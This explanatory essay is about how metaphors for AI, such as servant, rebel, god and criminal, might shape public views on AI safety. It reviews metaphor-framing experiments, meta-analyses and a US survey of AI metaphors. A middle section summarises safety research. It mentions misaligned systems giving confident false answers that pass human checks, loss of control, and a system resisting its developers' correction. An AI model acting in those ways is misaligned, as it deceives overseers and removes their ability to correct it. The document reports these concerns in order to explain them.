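# How moral and religious metaphors in popular writing shape public beliefs about AI safety

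## What are moral and religious metaphors for AI, and what do they imply?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people associate with thinking, such as answering questions, writing computer code or steering a car. Developers train most current systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. In training, they adjust a very large mathematical model over huge numbers of examples and trials until its outputs score well on a measure the developers have chosen. Because this is hard to picture, people who write about AI for a general audience usually compare it to something more familiar. Some comparisons are technical or commercial, such as a tool or the new electricity. Others are moral or religious and present AI as a character: a servant who exists to obey, a rebel who turns on its makers, a god or demon with powers beyond human reach, a saint who knows what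 is right, or a criminal who does wrong on purpose.

The character a metaphor gives AI might matter for AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or pursuit of the wrong aims. People who picture a servant seem likely to want different things from a government than people who picture a demon, and to react differently when a chatbot declines a request. This is a plausible guess that needs testing.

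### How a metaphor carries conclusions

In *Metaphors we live by*, the best-known account of metaphor, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson (2003; first published in 1980) describe the essence of metaphor as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". They hold that metaphor is primarily a matter of thought and action, and only secondarily of words. English speakers, for example, treat argument as war when they attack an opponent's position, defend their own, and win or lose. People who see argument this way can overlook its cooperative side, such as the time an opponent gives to reach an understanding.

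Researchers call the familiar thing (war) the source and the thing described (argument) the target. An entailment is a conclusion that the metaphor invites. If time is money, then time is a limited resource, which makes it valuable and possible to waste. The source never matches the target completely. For example, nobody can get back the hours spent on a failed project or deposit time in a bank.

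Take "AI is a servant". The source is a household servant, the target is an AI system such as a chatbot, and the features line up roughly like this:

- The master becomes the user.
- An order becomes a typed request.
- The duty to obey becomes an expectation that the system will do whatever the user asks.
- Loyalty to the household becomes an absence of competing aims.
- Disobedience becomes a refusal, meaning that the system declines to do what a user or developer asks.
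- Dismissal becomes switching the system off or moving to a rival product.

The first two correspondences are fairly harmless. The later ones imply that a servant should obey, which makes refusal look insolent, and that whoever gave the order is responsible for the result.

The servant metaphor obscures several differences between servants and AI systems. Unlike a servant with one household, a chatbot is shaped by both the company that trained it and the user, who may want different things. A trained system may also follow an instruction literally and miss the intent, which a human servant usually grasps. A flaw in a popular chatbot appears in every copy at once, while a servant's bad habit affects one household. A servant's wages, days off and family have no counterpart in AI. The word "servant" also suggests constant direction, so it poorly describes systems that work through long tasks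 with little supervision. One framework cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a paper on how people make sense of AI, reserves "servant" for systems with little autonomy and much human involvement, and uses "assistant" for those with high autonomy and low involvement.

All five characters are cases of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as intentions or feelings to something that is not human. Gods and demons count because people give them wishes and tempers. What each metaphor implies depends on the kind of person it makes of AI. "Servant" and "criminal" both humanise the machine, but they lead to nearly opposite conclusions about whom to hold responsible. Lakoff and Johnson make the same point with inflation, which English speakers treat specifically as an adversary that robs and outwits them, so governments declare war on it, set targets and ask for sacrifices.

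Lakoff and Johnson built their original case mainly on lists of English expressions. These lists are good evidence that speakers have a metaphor available, but much weaker evidence that hearing it changes anyone's mind. Their 2003 afterword adds psychological experiments, studies of gesture and other support, though critics have continued to ask for more empirical validation. Their strongest claim about influence is that people who accept a metaphor come to see its entailments as true, which leaves open whether a given reader will accept it.

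### The five descriptions side by side

Two recent catalogues help to place the five characters among the many other ways of talking about AI. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, sorted 685 metaphors from a database called MetaNet into themes and checked the themes against 82 studies of political language. The outcome is a list of 49 frames, a frame being a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. "Power and hierarchy/slavery", "mythical/Judeochristian" and "policing" are on the list, and cover the servant, the god or demon and the criminal reasonably well. The rebel and the saint have no entry of their own. The material is political language in general, all of it from English-language publications, and Stone has yet to test whether independent coders would sort it the same way. (The paper's method section also labels source and target the opposite way round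 from the usual usage.)

Legal researcher Matthijs Maas gathered 55 analogies specifically for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. His list includes the slave, "god-like AI", the demon, an idiot savant and a blurry JPEG of the web. It also includes criminals, but as people who use AI as a tool. Neither catalogue measures how common each metaphor is in the press or in conversation.

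The table sets out what each of the five characters implies, worked out in the same way as the servant example.

| AI as | Its motive | Main danger | A refusal means | Who is to blame | Natural remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | To please its master | Disobedience, or a bad master | Insolence or a defect | Whoever gave the order | Firmer control |
| Rebel | Freedom, or resentment | Revolt against humans | The revolt has begun | The AI, and makers who lost their grip | Restraint or shutdown |
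| God or demon | A purpose beyond human grasp, or malice | Domination or ruin | A decree, or a trick | Whoever summoned it | Submission, or never summoning it |
| Saint | Goodness | People ignore its counsel | An act of conscience | Whoever asked for something wrong | Trust and imitation |
| Criminal | Gain or ill will | Deliberate harm to victims | Defiance of authority | The AI as culprit | Policing and punishment |

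These entries are inferences from what English-speaking readers commonly know about figures such as servants and saints, and some entries could be different. For example, a rebel can be a freedom fighter, in which case the remedy is fairer treatment. The table shows what each metaphor suggests. Whether readers draw those conclusions is an empirical question, and they may well enjoy a story about a demon without wanting anything banned.

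### What AI safety researchers worry about

Safety researchers mostly sort harms by cause, because different causes call for different precautions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, distinguishes four areas, including misuse and mistakes. In misuse, a person deliberately gets the system to help with something harmful, as when a hacker asks for help attacking critical infrastructure. In a mistake, the system causes harm but had no information indicating that it would. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a blackout.

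Misalignment is the technical term for an AI system having the wrong aims. Training favours whatever scores well, which can differ from what the developers wanted. A system might learn to give confident answers that pass human checks, even though it has the information to tell that they are false. The fourth area, structural risk, covers harms that arise from many people, companies and systems acting on one another, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

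*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a broader assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, groups the risks slightly differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists "loss of control", the prospect of AI systems operating beyond anyone's ability to direct or stop them, under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. Loss of control is a mainstream enough research topic that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing it.

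The rebel story and the research concern about misalignment can both end with a system out of control, but they differ on the cause. A system can be misaligned without feeling resentment or wanting to be free. Shah and colleagues include cases in which a system has picked up something like an instinctive bias, or in which training has taught it that a harmful action is good. The servant metaphor suits misuse fairly well, since a loyal servant will carry out a bad master's harmful orders. None of the five metaphors fits mistakes well, except perhaps that of a clumsy servant, and structural risks involve no single agent for a metaphor to depict.

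Researchers use figurative language too. The same DeepMind paper calls the misaligned system "an adversary" and, borrowing from computer security, suggests treating it as an untrusted insider. Under the paper's definition of misalignment, the system "knowingly" causes harm, and a footnote explains that the word is meant very broadly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, cites the researcher Melanie Mitchell's warning that even a phrase like "AI thinks" can mislead scientists as well as the public. The review does not call for abandoning every mental term. The useful distinction is therefore whether writers explain the limits of their metaphors.

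Refusals need similarly careful interpretation. Developers train models to decline harmful requests as a precaution against misuse, so a chatbot that won't help with a cyberattack may be working as its makers intended. It may also decline a harmless request by mistake. A system that resisted its developers' attempts to correct it would be refusing too, and that is close to what safety researchers fear most.

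### How an analogy can reach policy

Maas argues that analogies for a technology influence what inventors and investors pursue, which effects scholars study, what reaches the political agenda, how officials see their options, and how legislatures and courts respond. One of his examples is "cyberspace". For more than a decade the US military treated the internet as another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, which in his account expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. This history is suggestive, but we can't test what would have happened with a different word, and the armed forces might have wanted such a command whatever people called the internet.

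His example from liability law shows more clearly how an analogy can affect an outcome. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that their users post. If a court likens a chatbot to a search engine, the company behind it may enjoy some of that protection. If the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content, the company may be liable for false or unlawful output. The analogy matters here because courts routinely extend old rules to new cases that resemble earlier ones, so the comparison a court chooses helps determine which rule it applies.

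Newspaper readers have no such procedure to follow. A metaphor can move public opinion only by changing what people believe or want, and legal cases cannot show that metaphors do this. Maas himself treats the influence of metaphors on policy as real but limited.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Text analysis identifies the metaphors in a set of articles, speeches or posts, and sometimes counts them. It can establish what writers publish and which features of AI they emphasize, but not how readers interpret the texts. Stone warns that analysts of political language sometimes cite experiments from other fields to make claims about the effects of the texts they study seem better supported than they are.

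Researchers use correlational surveys to see which of people's existing views tend to go together. They might find that people who call AI a demon also have a higher risk perception, meaning that they judge harm from AI to be more likely or more serious. But this wouldn't show why. The word may have made them more afraid, they may have chosen it because they were already afraid, or something else, such as a religious upbringing or a taste for horror films, may explain both answers.

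To separate these possibilities, researchers run survey experiments in which they give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers. Because the groups are random, a difference between them larger than chance would normally produce can be attributed to the text. *Method, Mind, and Morality* mentions studies of this general kind, in which researchers described a chatbot to users as a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional, among other things, and measured its perceived warmth (whether it seemed to mean well) and competence (whether it seemed able).

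Researchers can detect such a difference even when it is too small to matter. Suppose 5,000 people read that AI is a servant, another 5,000 read that it is a rebel, and both groups rate its danger from 1 to 7. With a typical spread of answers, a gap of a tenth of a point would pass the usual statistical tests but make almost no practical difference to what the public thinks. Experiments also have trouble measuring the effect of years of exposure. Participants typically read one short passage and answer a few minutes later, whereas a person who grew up on films about murderous robots has met the metaphor hundreds of times, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to such an upbringing.

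## Can a metaphor change what people think about a public issue?

The best-known experiments on this question concern crime in Addison, a fictional American city. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, described Addison's crime problem to some readers as a beast and to others as a virus. To find out what each metaphor implies, they first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or virus. Everyone who imagined a wild beast preying on a city wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to trace its source and slow its spread, for example with a vaccine or a hygiene campaign. If readers apply the same reasoning to crime, those who read "beast" should want more police and prisons, and those who read "virus" should want better schools and less poverty.

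### The crime experiments

In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report. Half the copies began "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" and went on to describe crime "lurking in" every neighbourhood. In the other half, crime was a virus infecting the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. The rest of the report was the same and was mostly statistics, such as a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences, more jails) and social reform (a better economy, education or health care).

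Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four variations with American adults recruited online. In the first, the two reports differed by only one word in the first sentence, "beast" or "virus". In the second, the report contained neither word, but readers gave a synonym for one of them before reading it. In the last two, readers chose one of four areas to investigate (schools and youth programmes, the economy, the police, or prisons), with the metaphor in either the first or the last sentence of the report.

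| Where the word appeared | Readers' task | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report's first sentence, with matching verbs | Propose a solution | 74% | 56% |
| Report's first sentence | Propose a solution | 71% | 54% |
| Synonym task before the report | Propose a solution | 64% | 65% |
| Report's first sentence | Choose an area to investigate | 40% | 22% |
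| Report's last sentence | Choose an area to investigate | 31% | 36% |

The synonym result counts against the simplest explanation, that the word "beast" just brings hunting and cages to mind. Thinking about beasts made no difference unless the report had called crime a beast. It is more surprising that the metaphor made no detectable difference when it came in the last sentence, because those readers had it freshest in memory when they answered. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that readers use a metaphor to organize the information that follows it. For instance, the Addison report mentions "defense systems" that "have weakened", which suggests something different if readers are picturing a predator rather than an infection. When the metaphor comes at the end, readers have already made sense of the report without it.

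When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% of the students picked the metaphor, and most picked the crime statistics.

In real policy debates, people usually choose between proposals that somebody else has made. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore gave 939 people a list of four or five policies and asked which was best. Enforcement policies were the first choice of 42% of those who read about crime as a "beast" and 31% of those who read about it as a "virus", a smaller gap than when people proposed their own policies. Many participants could not recall the metaphor moments later, yet their choices matched it 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who remembered it. With no influence, the figure would be about 50%.

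### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, thought these studies left room for other explanations. The two versions of the crime report were meant to differ by one word, but both contained other metaphors ("in good shape", "succumbed to crime") that could reinforce either the beast or the virus metaphor, so they wrote a second version without them. They also added a plain opening, "Crime is a problem", to see which way each metaphor moved people's views. In two of their four experiments, they asked for policy preferences both before and after the reading. The first experiment was in Dutch and concerned the real city of Almere, while the others concerned Addison and had American readers. After exclusions, the samples were 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. By their calculation, the last was large enough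 to probably detect a small effect.

The four experiments showed no effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting metaphors. The score counted how many of a reader's top two policies were enforcement policies, so it ran from 0 to 2. In the largest experiment it averaged 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". Reading about crime did seem to increase support for enforcement, whichever version people read. The average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch readers and from 0.75 to 1.15 among American ones. Someone could therefore want more police after reading an article that calls crime a "beast" without the metaphor being the cause. Alarming articles about AI may also change readers' views without their metaphors being the cause.

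Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, attributed the problem to one of the answer options, "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach". Raters in their earlier work had scored this policy at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), so both teams had counted it as enforcement. In 2014, 242 new raters gave it an average score of 37, on the reform side. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then repeated the experiment with 526 people and pooled the results with those of 350 people from the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues. Under the old coding, "virus" readers chose enforcement more often than "beast" readers, the reverse of the prediction. With neighbourhood watch counted as reform, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose enforcement.

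The recoding is defensible, since separate people supplied the ratings, but the evidence is weaker than the reply suggests. In a simple comparison, the difference between 34.0% and 29.6% is not statistically significant for a sample of this size (p is about 0.16, and the usual threshold is 0.05). It becomes significant only in a statistical model that also includes factors such as the readers' sex, age and party. Most of the difference in the raw choices came from neighbourhood watch itself, which 31.6% of "virus" readers and 20.3% of "beast" readers chose. Jobs and welfare, an obvious reform policy, was if anything more popular among "beast" readers.

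A further experiment gave better evidence because it removed the ambiguous answer and offered only street patrols or education reform. Among its 521 participants, 61.0% of those who read the "beast" metaphor preferred patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the "virus" metaphor, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039). In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had found a larger gap between the metaphors (about 20 percentage points) than between the parties (8 or 9). In this experiment, however, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats preferred patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

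The reply also objects to "Crime is a problem" as a neutral comparison. Raters thought this wording made crime sound much less severe than either metaphor did, and found it a far more ordinary way to talk. Removing a metaphor changes several things at once, which complicates nearly every study that compares metaphorical with plain wording. But this objection can't explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between "beast" and "virus", because that comparison doesn't need a neutral text.

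Our best guess is that the crime metaphors have an effect, but that it is closer to 5 percentage points than to 18. The 2011 experiments were far too small to measure a 5-point effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 34% and 29%, researchers need roughly 1,350 readers for each version, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky had between about 80 and 230. When a small study detects a small effect, it usually exaggerates it, because only an unusually large gap is statistically significant in a small sample. The result for metaphors in the last sentence rests on 172 people, so it is also weak support for a theory of how metaphors work.

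### The average effect across many experiments

Results from one topic and one pair of metaphors may not hold for others. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Sopory and Dillard's meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), covered studies that compared metaphorical messages with literal ones. It found an average correlation of r = 0.07 between the use of metaphor and attitude change.

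A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a correlation of 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in people's answers that is associated with the difference in wording. For a correlation of 0.07, that share is 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, or about 0.5%.

Researchers often convert r into d, the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). For groups of equal size, d = 2r / √(1 − r²), which gives about 0.14. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a fifth of a point. If we picked at random one person who read the metaphor and one who read the literal version, the metaphor reader would be the more persuaded of the two about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the metaphor made no difference.

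Sopory and Dillard also report a much larger figure, r = 0.42, under the best conditions, when a message about a familiar subject uses a single new metaphor early and does not extend it. That accounts for about 18% of the variation and is equivalent to a d of 0.93, a large effect. However, this figure rests on fewer studies than the overall average, and few newspaper articles would meet all of these conditions.

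*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is the most relevant meta-analysis for public issues. It pooled 91 studies of political topics with 34,783 participants, including the four by Steen and colleagues. The 2011 crime experiments did not qualify because they had no version without a metaphor. The average effect was d = 0.11. On the same scale, the effect was about 0.4 in the first crime experiment and about 0.1 in the pooled reanalysis of 2015. Both of these figures compare two opposed metaphors, which should produce a larger difference than comparing a metaphor with a plain text.

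Brugman and colleagues distinguished two ways of using a metaphor. In 55 studies, researchers changed particular words, for example by writing that politicians were "under fire". In the other 36, a metaphorical idea organised the whole text, with or without metaphorical words. For example, a report can treat an election as a military campaign just by dwelling on each side's tactics. The average effect was d = 0.04 in the studies that changed words and d = 0.22 in those that organised the text around a metaphorical idea.

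The 0.22 probably includes a good deal that isn't metaphor, while the 0.04 is a cleaner estimate of what a change of words does. An article about campaign tactics contains different information from an article about the candidates' policies, and readers may be responding to the information. The researchers also identified the concept frames partly by whether the frame's name was metaphorical, and they counted a "view frame" because it likens opinions to looking at a landscape from some spot. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't establish that deep metaphors work and superficial ones don't.

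Changes of wording also affected beliefs, such as how threatening something is or who is to blame (d = 0.27), more than attitudes, such as which policy to support (d = 0.03). Brugman and colleagues found no reliable effect on what people intended to do. If this pattern holds for AI, a metaphor could make people somewhat more afraid without making them noticeably more supportive of regulation. However, the estimate for beliefs comes from only 16 studies and is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.48).

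Even these small averages may be too high. Effects were larger in journal articles (d = 0.13) than in sources such as dissertations and conference papers (d = 0.05), and two of three statistical checks suggested that studies with weak results were missing.

Metaphor is one way to frame an issue. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on all kinds of political framing. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. Framing can evidently change opinion, usually by more than a change in metaphorical wording does. A writer who frames an issue also chooses which considerations to raise, which gives readers more to respond to.

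### Why critical readings report stronger effects

Many scholars of political language would find these numbers implausibly low. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (Boeynaems, Burgers and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 109 studies. In 45 of them, scholars critically read real speeches and articles and related the metaphors to events in the world. In the other 64, researchers tested how people responded to metaphors, nearly always in an experiment. The critical readings typically reported strong effects in the direction of the metaphor, while the studies of people's responses had much less consistent results.

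This is partly because the two groups study different metaphors. The critical readers' examples came from real debates and were more negative and extreme. Some likened political opponents to parasites, or immigration to a natural disaster. Of their 67 metaphorical frames, 11 also contained hyperbole (deliberate exaggeration), compared with 2 of the 138 in the response studies. Hostile metaphors from real campaigns may well influence people more than mild ones in made-up reports.

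The methods differ too, and the experimenters' are stronger, because a scholar who starts from a striking metaphor and a striking outcome will nearly always find an effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 paper mentions the "war on drugs", for example. President Reagan declared it in the 1980s, longer sentences for drug crimes followed, and the US incarceration rate more than quadrupled. A critical reader can argue convincingly that the metaphor helped to fill the prisons, but politicians who already wanted longer sentences had every reason to talk of war. The same problem arises with "cyberspace" and US Cyber Command.

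Critics object that the experiments use short, artificial texts about unfamiliar places, and that people may respond differently to real politics. This is a fair reason to doubt the small effects the experiments found, but it isn't evidence that the true effects are large.

### How a metaphor might persuade

Sopory and Dillard reviewed six explanations of why a metaphor might persuade better than literal language. One is that readers enjoy working out what a metaphor means, and this enjoyment makes them view the message more favourably. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, tested something close to this with opinion pieces calling for the United Nations to intervene in a conflict between two invented countries. Depending on the version, the region would be "entangled" in war (a fresh metaphor), "trapped" in it (a stock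 one) or simply "involved". In two experiments, with 301 and 608 people, readers noticed the novelty of the fresh metaphors, those who noticed it tended to like the text more, and those who liked the text tended to support the policy. These links are only suggestive, because Ahrens and colleagues could randomly assign the metaphors but not how much readers liked the text. People who already favoured intervention may have liked the article for that reason.

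Another explanation is that a good metaphor makes a speaker more credible by making them seem cleverer or more trustworthy. Sopory and Dillard's results are evidence against this. Metaphors made no measurable difference to how competent communicators seemed (r = −0.01) or how good their character seemed (r = −0.02), and made them seem only slightly more dynamic (r = 0.06).

Three of the explanations concern mental effort. Working out a metaphor might use up attention that readers would otherwise give to objections. It might instead make them think harder about the subject and draw more connections. Or a metaphor might persuade best when it takes as much effort as the reader can give, and work less well if it is too elaborate for a tired reader or too trivial for an alert one. These explanations make different predictions about distracted readers, so experiments could in principle tell them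 apart.

The sixth explanation, that a metaphor helps readers organise the arguments in a message, had the most support in the meta-analysis. It fits the finding that metaphors work best near the start of a text. It is also close to Thibodeau and Boroditsky's account, in which readers match parts of the source to parts of the target and then apply conclusions about the source to the target. When crime is described as a beast, for example, they match the beast to criminals and the cage to prison.

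It is unclear whether readers need to notice a metaphor for it to influence them. The crime studies suggest they don't, since people who had forgotten the metaphorical word gave answers that fit it as often as people who remembered it. But they may have noticed the word while reading and forgotten it a minute later. Steen and colleagues cite other research in which metaphors persuaded people more when they recognised them as metaphors.

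### When the effect grows or shrinks

New metaphors seem to persuade better, so old ones like the servant or the rebel may have less influence than some people fear. The effect of familiarity with the subject is less clear. Sopory and Dillard found that metaphors persuaded best when the subject was familiar. Steen and colleagues suggest nearly the reverse, that readers may use a metaphor only when they need it to understand the subject, and that crime is too easy to understand for "beast" to add much. Many people use AI but few could explain how it works, so it isn't obvious which idea applies.

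Prior opinion probably limits a metaphor's effect. In the 2011 crime studies, 63% of answers from Democrats and Independents matched the metaphor, but only 49% of answers from Republicans did, which is about what chance would produce. Thibodeau and Boroditsky doubt that Republicans resist framing in general. They cite an experiment in which calling a carbon charge an "offset" instead of a "tax" won over many Republicans, while Democrats supported it under either name. On this view, people are hard to persuade on issues where they have already taken a side.

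A metaphor can also backfire. In two experiments, with 411 and 407 people, Boeynaems, Burgers and Konijn found that metaphor and hyperbole could make the rhetoric of right-wing anti-immigration politicians less persuasive, depending on the voter (*When figurative frames decrease political persuasion*). Sometimes a metaphor has several effects at once. Ahrens and colleagues cite research linking descriptions of illness as a war both to a more positive view of patients and to more fatalistic beliefs.

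Framing has less effect when people also see rival frames of the same issue. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in the more realistic experiments, which included such competition. A newspaper reader may see AI called a tool, a threat and a colleague in the same week, whereas readers in most of the crime experiments saw only one metaphor.

We know less about how long these effects last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's online experiments took about five minutes, and participants answered straight after reading. We can't tell from these experiments whether a shift in opinion would fade within hours or last for years.

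### One exposure and years of repetition

People encounter the metaphors that matter in public life repeatedly, but experiments seldom test repeated exposure, and the meta-analyses can't show its effect. When a study exposed people to frames more than once, or questioned them more than once, Brugman and colleagues counted only the first occasion. Their d of 0.04 for metaphorical words therefore estimates the effect of a single exposure.

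Multiplying the effect of one exposure by the number of exposures doesn't work either. If every exposure added 0.04 standard deviations and nothing wore off, fifty articles would shift opinion by two standard deviations, enough to put the average reader above roughly 98% of people who had read none. Public opinion rarely moves that far because of a word, so most of each exposure's effect must fade, overlap with the effects of earlier ones, or be offset by rival metaphors.

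Repeating a metaphor could still have a substantial effect. In the experiment where people chose what to investigate, those who read the "beast" metaphor more often wanted to know about police and prisons. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that if people look for information that suits the metaphor they began with, they will find more reasons to believe it, and a small initial effect could grow. But this remains a conjecture, because nobody in that experiment read the information and then gave their opinion again.

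Past exposure can also hide a metaphor's effect from experimenters. Suppose years of films and headlines about rebellious machines have already made people as wary of AI as such stories can. One more story would then change nothing, and a single-exposure experiment would show no effect even though the metaphor had already influenced people a great deal. The result would be the same if the metaphor had never mattered. To tell these two cases apart, researchers could randomly vary what people read about a fairly new subject over several months, then ask for their views some weeks after the reading stopped.

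## Which metaphors do journalists and the public use for AI?

A metaphor's influence on people can depend partly on how often they come across it and whether they use it themselves. The best evidence on which metaphors people use comes from Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University. Over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …", and analysed 11,789 metaphors.

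People answered in their own words, so the answers show what came to mind without a list to choose from. But several people wrote about the best metaphor for "how AI works", which suggests they thought they were being asked how it works. Someone who expects AI to ruin the world might still say it works like a calculator.

### The twenty most common comparisons

Software first grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers refined the groups by hand until they had 20. The software then compared every answer with the average of each group and assigned it to the closest one if the match was close enough. About 10% of answers (1,160) matched no group.

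| AI is like a | Examples | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculator, engine, Swiss Army knife | 1,233 | 10.5% |
| Brain | External brain, human brain without emotions | 1,187 | 10.1% |
| Search engine | Google with better answers | 1,029 | 8.7% |
| Assistant | Personal assistant, employee | 941 | 8.0% |
| Robot | A robot that tries to think, the Terminator | 886 | 7.5% |
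| Computer | Powerful data-processing software | 858 | 7.3% |
| Library | Encyclopedia, librarian | 610 | 5.2% |
| Shaper of the future | The arrival of smartphones | 581 | 4.9% |
| Genie | Wizard, fortune teller | 498 | 4.2% |
| Mirror | Distorted mirror, echo chamber | 419 | 3.6% |
| Child | A child who learns from those around it | 419 | 3.6% |
| Synthesizer | Painter combining materials | 411 | 3.5% |
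| Teacher | Professor, coach | 356 | 3.0% |
| Friend | Genius friend | 286 | 2.4% |
| Life form | Plant, tree of knowledge | 229 | 1.9% |
| Animal | Dog in training, tame wolf | 210 | 1.8% |
| Unexplored realm | Ocean, jungle | 200 | 1.7% |
| God | All-knowing deity | 141 | 1.2% |
| Folklore figure | Fairy godmother, ghost, angel, devil | 78 | 0.7% |
| Thief | Plagiarist, stealer of jobs | 57 | 0.5% |

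Gods, folklore figures and thieves together make up 276 answers, or 2.3% of the total, and including genies raises the share to 6.6%. The folklore row includes fairy godmothers who are "there to help you with whatever you need" as well as devils, so devils must be rarer than the row's total. Technology leaders sometimes talk about AI in religious terms too, but many of the "god" answers seem to mean something modest, such as that AI knows a lot. The "thief" answers mostly describe AI as copying other people's work, a complaint also made in disputes over AI art.

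The assistant metaphor is the closest to a servant, but the people Cheng and colleagues quote talk about delegating tasks and putting up with mistakes, and don't mention obedience or loyalty. There is no separate group for rebel or saint metaphors. A few rebel metaphors are probably in the robot group, where one person mentioned the Terminator, and perhaps in the life-form group, which includes some life forms that might grow beyond human control.

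These counts are good evidence that few Americans in 2023 and 2024 thought first of a god, a devil or a criminal when they had to compare AI with something. The sampling error on the 2.3% is only about a quarter of a percentage point in either direction.

They are much weaker evidence about influence. Someone who answered "search engine" may have had the Terminator as a close second choice. In the crime experiments, hardly anyone named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them, so a metaphor might affect people who would never mention it. If only 0.5% of American adults think of AI as a thief, that is still more than a million people, easily enough to sustain a protest movement.

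### How to score a metaphor

Cheng and colleagues also wanted to know how human, how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI seem. For anthropomorphism, they used a language model called RoBERTa, which estimates how likely a word is to fill a gap in a sentence. In the answer "AI is a teacher", the software replaces "AI" with a gap and checks whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it":

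score = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

P is the probability that the model gives each word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this is 0.30 for "he", 0.20 for "she" and 0.05 for "it". The score is then log(0.50 / 0.05) = log 10, or about 2.3 using natural logarithms. For "AI is a calculator", invented probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40 give log(0.02 / 0.40), or about −3.0. The researchers counted any metaphor with a score above zero as anthropomorphic, whatever the score's exact size. If four out of ten metaphors scored above zero, the level of anthropomorphism would be 40%.

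This is a sensible way to process thousands of answers, but it measures how people talk and only indirectly what they believe. Someone who calls AI a thief may mean that a company took artists' work without paying, and may not think the machine has intentions. The pronoun test would probably still classify "AI is a thief" as human-like.

To score metaphors for warmth and competence, the team started with 6,180 words that earlier researchers had rated as signs of high or low warmth or competence. Software can turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team subtracted the average embedding of the cold words from that of the warm words to get a direction from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth score, from −1 to 1, is how closely its embedding points in that direction. They scored competence the same way.

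By this measure, every group except the thieves was warm on average, including gods and genies. But the method can miss a threat. One person compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving, but "you don't know if it may suddenly bite". The software gave this answer a positive warmth score, although it describes an unpredictable danger. A high average warmth score therefore doesn't show that people feel safe.

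### Warmer and more human-like over time

During the survey, the share of metaphors that made AI human-like rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Fortune (2025) described the results as a sign that society was coming to see AI as warmer and more human-like.

The percentages are relative to the starting level, so they may make small changes look large. For example, a rise in average warmth from 0.05 to 0.07 on the scale from −1 to 1 (invented numbers again) would be a 40% increase.

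The shares of six metaphor groups grew: teacher, friend, robot, god, assistant and child. Computer, synthesizer, search engine and mirror were among those that shrank. The researchers tested for trends by correlating each group's monthly share with time. With 12 monthly figures, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 in either direction to pass the usual statistical test. "Computer" passed easily (r = −0.92), while "god" (about 0.65) and "assistant" (about 0.6) passed narrowly. The "god" trend rests on about a dozen answers a month, since only 141 people in the survey compared AI to a god. Still, if nothing had changed, about one of the 20 groups should have passed by chance, and at least ten did.

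The average competence score may have fallen simply because people started using chatbots for conversation. "Computer", "synthesizer" and "search engine" are three of the four metaphors that scored highest on competence, and all three became less common. If people switch from "computer" to "friend", the average competence score falls and the warmth score rises, even if they think AI is as capable as ever.

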